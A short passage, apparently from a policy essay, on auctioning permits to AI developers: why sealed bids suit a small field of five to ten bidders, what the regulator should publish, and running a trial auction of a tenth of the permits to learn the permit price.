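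The trick could easily work among five to ten AI developers, though it would not work in Singapore's vehicle quota auctions, where thousands of people bid. Sealed bids would be safer in such a small auction, and the regulator should publish the final price and the winners but not every bid.

The regulator could first auction a tenth of the permits, after a practice round with no money at stake, to see how many developers bid above the reserve and which packages they ask for. Developers might bid low to keep later reserves down, so the regulator should announce in advance how it will use the results. Even if they did, the regulator would probably learn more about the price of a permit from this auction than from 30 years of spectrum sales.
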